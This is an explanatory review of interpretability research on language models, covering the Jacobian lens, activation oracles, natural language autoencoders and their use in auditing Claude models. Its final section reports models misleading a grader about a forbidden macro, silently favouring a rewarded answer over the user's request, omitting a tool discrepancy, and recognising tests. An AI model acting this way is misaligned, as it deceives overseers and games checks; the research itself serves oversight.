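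In the quarter-turn example, $J_\ell$ is the matrix that turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1). If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

The averaging is meant to separate a model's general tendency to output a word from how it uses a concept in one particular text. Strengthening a "spider" direction might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs, or "web" more likely in a story about a barn. Over many unrelated texts, these effects should mostly average out, leaving the direction's tendency to make the word "spider" itself more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

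Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to prefer derivatives to a trained map in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A trained map picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including anything that later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that further computation. Nanda also attributes much of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to including later positions. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Michael Jordan" but quite likely to come soon after.

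Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate concept, absent from both the input and the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two did on all six sets, even when it was computed from only ten prompts. It was the worst at predicting the model's next token, but they don't consider this a defect because they didn't design it for that.

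### The J-space

Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction for one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has numbers, so combinations of these vectors can generally produce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that are sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where $k$ is usually 25 or less.

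For example, suppose there are three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and $k$ is 1. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The J-space component of the activation (2, −1) is the nearest point on those rays, (2, 0). The remainder, (0, −1), lies outside the J-space.

In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the information in the activations is therefore outside the J-space.

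### Reporting a concept and holding it on instruction

In global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious access in the brain, many specialised processes work in parallel without awareness. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has a similar function in language models, but they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

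Most of their tests swap one concept for another. If the columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors for the two concepts, the edited activation is

$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),\qquad c=V^{+}h$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ lists how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

To test whether the J-space determines what a model can report, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". This is only mildly surprising, since J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on later words. For a stronger test, they estimated each concept's direction separately, using average activations. They split this direction into its J-space component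 and the remainder, then made swaps of equal size along each. They later did the same for questions with an unstated intermediate step.

| Swap along | New item among the five likeliest reports | New answer likeliest after an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

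The remainder contained about 93% of the variance in the report test and 85% to 90% in the reasoning test, yet it had much less effect. Most of that effect came from later layers putting the concept back into the J-space.

The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top J-lens word at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". These words almost never appeared without such an instruction.

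But merely mentioning a concept could raise it almost as much as an instruction to focus on it, so some of this may be priming. The model was also bad at suppressing concepts. When it was told not to think about each of 40 concepts, the concept still reached the top five J-lens words in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials, compared with 17% in the same model before chat training, and never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as self-monitoring, but acknowledge that the instruction itself may have caused it.

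### Silent reasoning

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but "spider" ranked high in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping in a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

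Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" as an intermediate step. If the concept swaps worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "eight", both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth. The J-lens also showed intermediate steps in order when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with 21 appearing first, then 42, and finally 49.

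A rhyme experiment tested backward planning. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" vector for the "light" vector, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, as backward planning requires. However, the "light" vector might also have made "morning" more likely because the two words are related.

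### Flexible and automatic uses

A workspace should make the same representation available for many purposes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representation of "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed accordingly. They then ran 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swap made the correct new answer the most likely one in 76 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

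The theory also predicts that automatic processes can run without the workspace. Sonnet 4.5 read eight passages whose language was never named. For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the language, and the famous author it named changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Across the passages, reports and inferences changed with the swap in essentially every trial, while continuations and the detection of foreign sentences hardly changed.

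Line length, which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks along a curve in its activations, showed a similar split. In 11 passages, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at about the right width with almost no numbers in its J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65, but did not change where the model broke lines.

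### Suppressing the J-space

To suppress the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to output next, so that the test would target internal reasoning more than output. The model remained fluent, and most of its next-token predictions in ordinary text changed little.

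Even with the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a given passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

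The trivia result doesn't fit well with the idea that only flexible reasoning needs the J-space, because recalling a fact often takes one step. Most of the tasks the model still did well on require it to choose or copy an answer, while most of those it did worse on require it to produce its own words. Removing J-lens vectors may therefore partly impair the model's ability to prepare words more than one token ahead, which the researchers' precaution would not have prevented.

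### Where in the network it happens

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth on a scale from 0 to 100. Before about layer 38, J-lens readouts were mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, the readouts contained concepts that often persisted over several tokens. In the last few layers, they switched to showing the next token.

A lens that works badly in early layers would produce the same pattern, so the researchers also looked for the boundary without using the J-lens. They mixed the token embeddings of two country names in different proportions and gave the model the result as input. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This suggests that something changes in the network at that depth, although early layers may still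 hold concepts that the J-lens can't read.

The model's weights also amplify J-lens vectors more than random directions. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward layer amplified them up to about ten times as much, but it amplified the outputs of individual neurons no more than random directions. This is consistent with many parts of the network reading from the J-space, though the measurement tested each direction alone, not within a normal activation.

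### Training what the model would say

If a model reasons with representations of words it could say, changing what it would say when asked a question should also change how it acts when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote the target answers itself, using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed these principles from the examples and trained the model only on the answers.

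The tests did not prompt the model to reflect. In one, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. Its dishonesty score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. In another, the model had hidden instructions to mislead users, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in its J-space.

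Training on text about honesty could improve behaviour in many ways, so the lower scores alone are weak evidence for the workspace account. Removing the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection provides better evidence. On the summaries, this raised the trained model's score from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, so nearly all of the improvement depended on those vectors. On the deception test, removal raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the original model's by 0.10, so much of that effect may be unrelated to the training.

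### How far the comparison with the brain holds

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare these findings with the version of the theory they helped develop for the brain. They see close parallels in reportability, limited capacity, flexible use and the separation of deliberate from automatic processing. In one of the further tests they asked for, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often.

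The evidence for other parts of the comparison is weaker. In the brain, information enters the workspace through a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity called ignition. The experiment with mixed country names shows a sharp switch, but Dehaene and Naccache think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated in the model. The J-space also has 25 active vectors, while human working memory is usually thought to hold three or four items. But many of these vectors overlap in meaning, and when Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

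The brain also sustains its workspace with loops of activity, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Successive layers may serve some of the same function as these loops, and the model can take its own earlier output as input. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of individual conversations, so its representation of itself is probably very different from a person's.

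Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a more basic objection in the external commentary. In the classic theory, the workspace connects separate modules, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that language models have any. Without modules, it is less clear what it means to broadcast information to the whole system. The J-space could still be a widely used store of intermediate results, which is the claim that matters most for interpreting models.

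### Replications and limits

Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, which is good evidence that they are not unique to Claude. On some Qwen prompts, however, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well. In those cases, it is harder to rule out that the concept's vector already contained part of the answer. Nanda accepts that models have a working memory of this kind but is less sure about the details of its structure.

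An amateur experimenter reported a failed replication on two small versions of GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. This doesn't contradict the original results, because the J-lens was also the worst at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which is more of a problem because it is supposed to capture later words. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the experiment did not test intermediate concepts or swaps. Small models may therefore still have a J-space, or one may develop only in larger models.

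Even in large models, some J-lens lists make no sense, and nobody can yet predict which tasks a model will use the J-space for. Nanda expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and so recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. In safety audits, finding no sign of a hidden plan in these lists is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

The vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. "Prompt injection", an attempt to slip instructions into a model's input, appears as two separate words that a reader must connect. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive vectors for whole phrases, but adding phrases to the vocabulary would still not show how the listed items relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about a spider's legs or from a story about eight spiders. Telling these apart requires something closer to a sentence,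 and some researchers train separate models to produce one.

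## Models trained to describe activations in sentences

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in English. Its output needs no labelling, but a language model can write fluently about anything, so the main difficulty is checking whether its descriptions are true.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. The oracle's input consists of a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

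$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of any size, including the difference between two models' activations.

An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one whose activations it will read. It then learns from about a million examples of three tasks:

- It answers questions about an assistant's instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate, from activations recorded during the conversation.
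- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- It receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and writes up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from a prompt that did not contain the word, and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that followed coded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning.

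An oracle that is right 21% of the time would be more useful if it marked its guesses, but its training does not teach it to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rephrasing a question changed the scores of similar oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

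The oracle can also guess from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" because the question makes that answer plausible. Supervised training is also limited to examples where researchers already know what the activations contain.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed both the questions and the labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into text and back, and its training rewards text from which the activation can be recovered. It works as follows:

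1. Record activations from one layer of the target model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and rescale each to length one.
2. Give an activation to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and the verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off after the chosen layer. A learned linear map and a constant turn its activation at the last token into an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation $h$.
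4. Measure the squared distance between the two, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and train both copies to reduce it.

Plain copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Both are therefore first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The verbalizer begins by imitating another model's guesses about what an activation contains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

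After the warm start, the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor is trained at the same time by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

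The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that always output $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The unexplained variance could still be important, because directions with little variance can be essential to a model's output.

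The method requires a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Because every activation needs its own description, covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions become more informative during training, using five settings where they knew some of what the activation should contain. In one, a language model classified the source text from the description alone. In another, a symbol marked either all the right answers or only wrong ones in a long series of multiple-choice questions, and the researchers checked whether the description revealed which. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although some gains were small, such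 as the increase in classification accuracy for Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86%.

Two models that train together could also develop a private code, in which certain phrases or word orders carry information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would miss. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If a code had carried much of the information, these changes should have reduced the FVE sharply, but it fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening each description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, as expected, because it removed information.

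Descriptions often contain false claims about the input, called confabulations. To study them, the researchers had Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each with the source text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, one description correctly identified the subject of a text as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

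Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Readers can check a claim about the source text against the text itself, but they can't check a claim about what the model plans or believes this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and then test them with other methods, such as the "mouse" edit. They don't know whether claims about the model's processing are wrong as often as claims about its input.

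### Reading the text or reading the model

A verbalizer might recover the input text from the activations and then answer as any language model would, without using anything specific to the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on verbalizers that predate activation oracles in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

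The first tests were six question-answering tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency. A verbalizer that read the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had an average accuracy of 0.64. The ordinary Llama model, given the input text and the question but no activations, also scored 0.64. High scores on these tasks are therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text.

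Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of a single layer. Given the reconstructed text, the ordinary Llama model again averaged 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore work entirely by reconstructing the text and answering from it, although the result doesn't show that it does.

Their remaining experiments used facts about invented people. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies, prompted it with only a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about that person. When the biographies matched what the names suggested, the fine-tuned verbalizer identified the country of origin 72% of the time. After they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, so the earlier success came mainly from guessing based on the name. When the names and facts were both fantasy, it scored zero on all six questions.

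More worryingly, a verbalizer can report facts from its own training as if the target model had learned them. In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts and gave it activations from a target that had never learned them. It still gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing among ten options would explain the lowest score but not the highest.

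The failures on invented people are weaker evidence than they seem, because the facts may have been hard to read from the activations by any method. In a version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe scored only 0.18 to 0.38. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts and did somewhat better: their oracles were right about 14% of the time on open models, where an untrained verbalizer was right about 5% of the time, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5.

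The secret-word results answer the objection better, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge links a given model to its word. An oracle that names the word 21% of the time must be getting some information from the activations that is not in the text. The objection is therefore strongest against the benchmarks. It means that a correct answer is informative only if the text alone would not have been enough to produce it, but it doesn't show that verbalizers can never read anything specific to a model.

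The same objection applies to natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full input would probably do well in all five of their settings. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites experiments by Audrey Anurin, who concluded that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the preceding text.

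Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some evidence that the descriptions reveal information Qwen3-8B could not report when asked directly about a text. They asked the model to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, giving it either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The text must have contained the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 could extract far more of it by reading. The verbalizer may have learned from its warm start to put such information into words, which would explain part of the gain.

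### Why better reconstruction can mean more false claims

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recover an activation, not that the description is correct. If a verbalizer described every tax form as "a sad poem", and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into a tax-form activation, the reconstruction could be excellent even though every description was false.

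Michael Zhang and Alex Turner produced something close to this. According to Denamganaï, they first trained one autoencoder on implausible claims instead of sensible ones. By the end of training, it had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The share of the normal autoencoder's claims rated plausible also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

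In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in more detail. They retrained autoencoders for three open models and used the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to check every claim against the source text. Unsupported claims and writing defects both became more common as the FVE rose. An index averaging the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count claims. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise throughout training will be correlated.

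For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. The judge could still use a description alone to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When one source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, the description contained several invented names but correctly indicated that a real name was being given. The 76% to 93% figures may overstate the errors, because a correct claim about what the model predicts will come next would count as unsupported if the text did not imply it.

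Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. The best possible reconstruction depends only on the average of all the activations that fit a description. For activations $H$ of length one, with an average of $\mu(z)$ given the description $z$, the lowest expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2\mid z\big]=2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero and the lowest error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative description.

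Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can now use the description "horizontal" to work out that the original was right. The table compares the two methods. A claim counts as unsupported if the source text contradicts it or does not support it.

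| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA also reduced writing defects by a third to a half. It was slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus, and slightly better for Gemma, at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of its claims were still unsupported. The flaw in the standard reward explains why some true statements receive no reward, but not why false details appear, and neither reward checks whether a statement is true.

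### Telling a true account from a false one

Someone who monitors a model by reading descriptions of its activations needs to tell true descriptions from false ones. Denamganaï tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and Denamganaï scored the description by the cosine similarity between that activation and the real one. This test should favour the autoencoder, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

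The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the true account, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and kept only the versions that a judge confirmed had changed in meaning. The original won 60.2% of comparisons with these altered versions (95% confidence interval 47.1% to 72.8%, over 35 conversations). Chance is 50%, so the reconstructor could barely detect a single false claim.

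The angle between the reconstructed activation and the real one was typically about 22 degrees. Changing one claim in the description increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly paraphrasing the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording a true description therefore increased the error more than making one of its claims false.

A private code does not seem to be the cause. In a separate test on 60 conversations, having an outside model reword the description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the reconstructor depends on word order, but the false rivals kept the original order.

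A weakness of the experiment is that it assumes the verbalizer's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released autoencoder for this model were unsupported or contradicted. If the rate was similar here, many comparisons were between two false claims, and a preference for the original in those cases was not a preference for the truth. The experiment also covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation, so it left out claims about the model's plans or intentions.

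Denamganaï proposes adding false rival accounts to the training and rewarding a description only if it helps distinguish the true account from the false ones. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would need a reliable supply of accounts known to be true.

### Longer training and auditing tasks

A verbalizer can get better at reconstruction without becoming more useful for auditing, which is the search for hidden knowledge or motives in a model. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and tracked their performance on several auditing tasks. Their work is not fully independent, since Mossing is at Anthropic and helped write the original paper on these autoencoders.

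One task tests whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The model sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answers the last question incorrectly, the researchers remove the mark and check whether the answer changes. A judge has to work out from the description whether the mark was responsible. That depends on what the model would have answered without the mark, so it is not simply a fact about the text.

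Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at revealing secret words and at describing concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. They got no better at detecting the influence of hints or at estimating a blogger's age. They got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method behind an answer to a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction was still improving.

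Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without a hint. That would not explain the declines, since the earlier scores show that the information was there. A description has limited space, so details that do more to reduce the reconstruction error may replace details that help an auditor.

The improved verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. In a final training phase of 50 rounds, a judge model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The new design did better on most tasks, though not on those involving hints or bloggers' ages, and the final phase made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When the judge was used throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can check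 claims only against the text, so it doesn't directly reward accuracy about the model's own processing.

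## Audits of deployed models: what activations show that the output does not

Before developers release a model, they test whether it lies, cheats or abuses its access to tools. The model's text doesn't always show why it behaved as it did or whether it recognised the test, so when Anthropic audited Claude models in 2026, it also examined their activations. Its tools included natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description, and the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a list of words.

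Researchers can check every reading from Othello-GPT against the real board, but they have no comparable record of what Claude represents during a conversation. A reading in an audit is therefore only a hypothesis until it is supported by other evidence, which can come from a changed prompt, the training data, an intervention or a different method. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies that built the models. Outsiders can't repeat the readings because they can't copy the activations of Claude or Gemini. In Anthropic's studies, other Claude models also did much of the grading.

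### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the activations from a conversation in which the model replied in Russian. Long before the reply began, the descriptions referred to the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

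They then counted language names in descriptions from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the coming reply appeared persistently, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random. Because all five transcripts contained a switch, the count doesn't show how often the descriptions mention a foreign language when the model goes on to reply in English.

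Because the references appeared so early, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's native language from faint cues and answer in it. They later found training examples of this kind. This strongly supports their suspicion, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate. Retraining the model without these examples would show how much of the language switching they caused.

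### A tool result that the model ignored

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output, and found the same source for 491. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, but the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer.

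The activations reveal less about whether the model meant to deceive. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to hide it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in a similar scenario, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything and "secret" just after the wrong result. The system prompt presented tool calls as private, which is enough to explain "hiding", so the early appearance of that word need not indicate an intention to deceive.

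### Unstated reasoning about a grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. According to descriptions of its activations, the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader, but none of this reasoning appeared in its text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler test on Opus 4.6. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its activations included the reward for even numbers, a suspicion that this was an alignment test, and both odd and even numbers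 as possible answers.

To test this reading, the researchers steered the model as they had with the "mouse" edit in the rhyme experiment, but replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. This is better evidence than the "mouse" edit, because nothing in the new text named the answer the model switched to. But the vector might simply have made the model more cautious about disobeying the user. Rewarding odd numbers while the user asks for an even one would not rule this out, since caution would again favour the user's request. A better check would be to add the same vector where no reward is at stake and see whether the model still becomes more obedient.

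The behaviour is sensitive to the size of the reward and to small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also used a different model and task, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for the interpretation of Mythos Preview's script.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. It matters because the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has access to emails revealing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and gave reasons without mentioning a test. However, a description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

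To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. They obtained a description for each token, and a language model judged whether the description expressed awareness of a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

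An error rate that seems low for one description can be high for a transcript. If the grader wrongly flags a description with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it wrongly flags a transcript with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

This is about 5% when $p$ is one in a thousand, and 78% when $p$ is 3%. The agreement rate alone therefore can't validate the measure, so the researchers needed transcripts from ordinary use as controls. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

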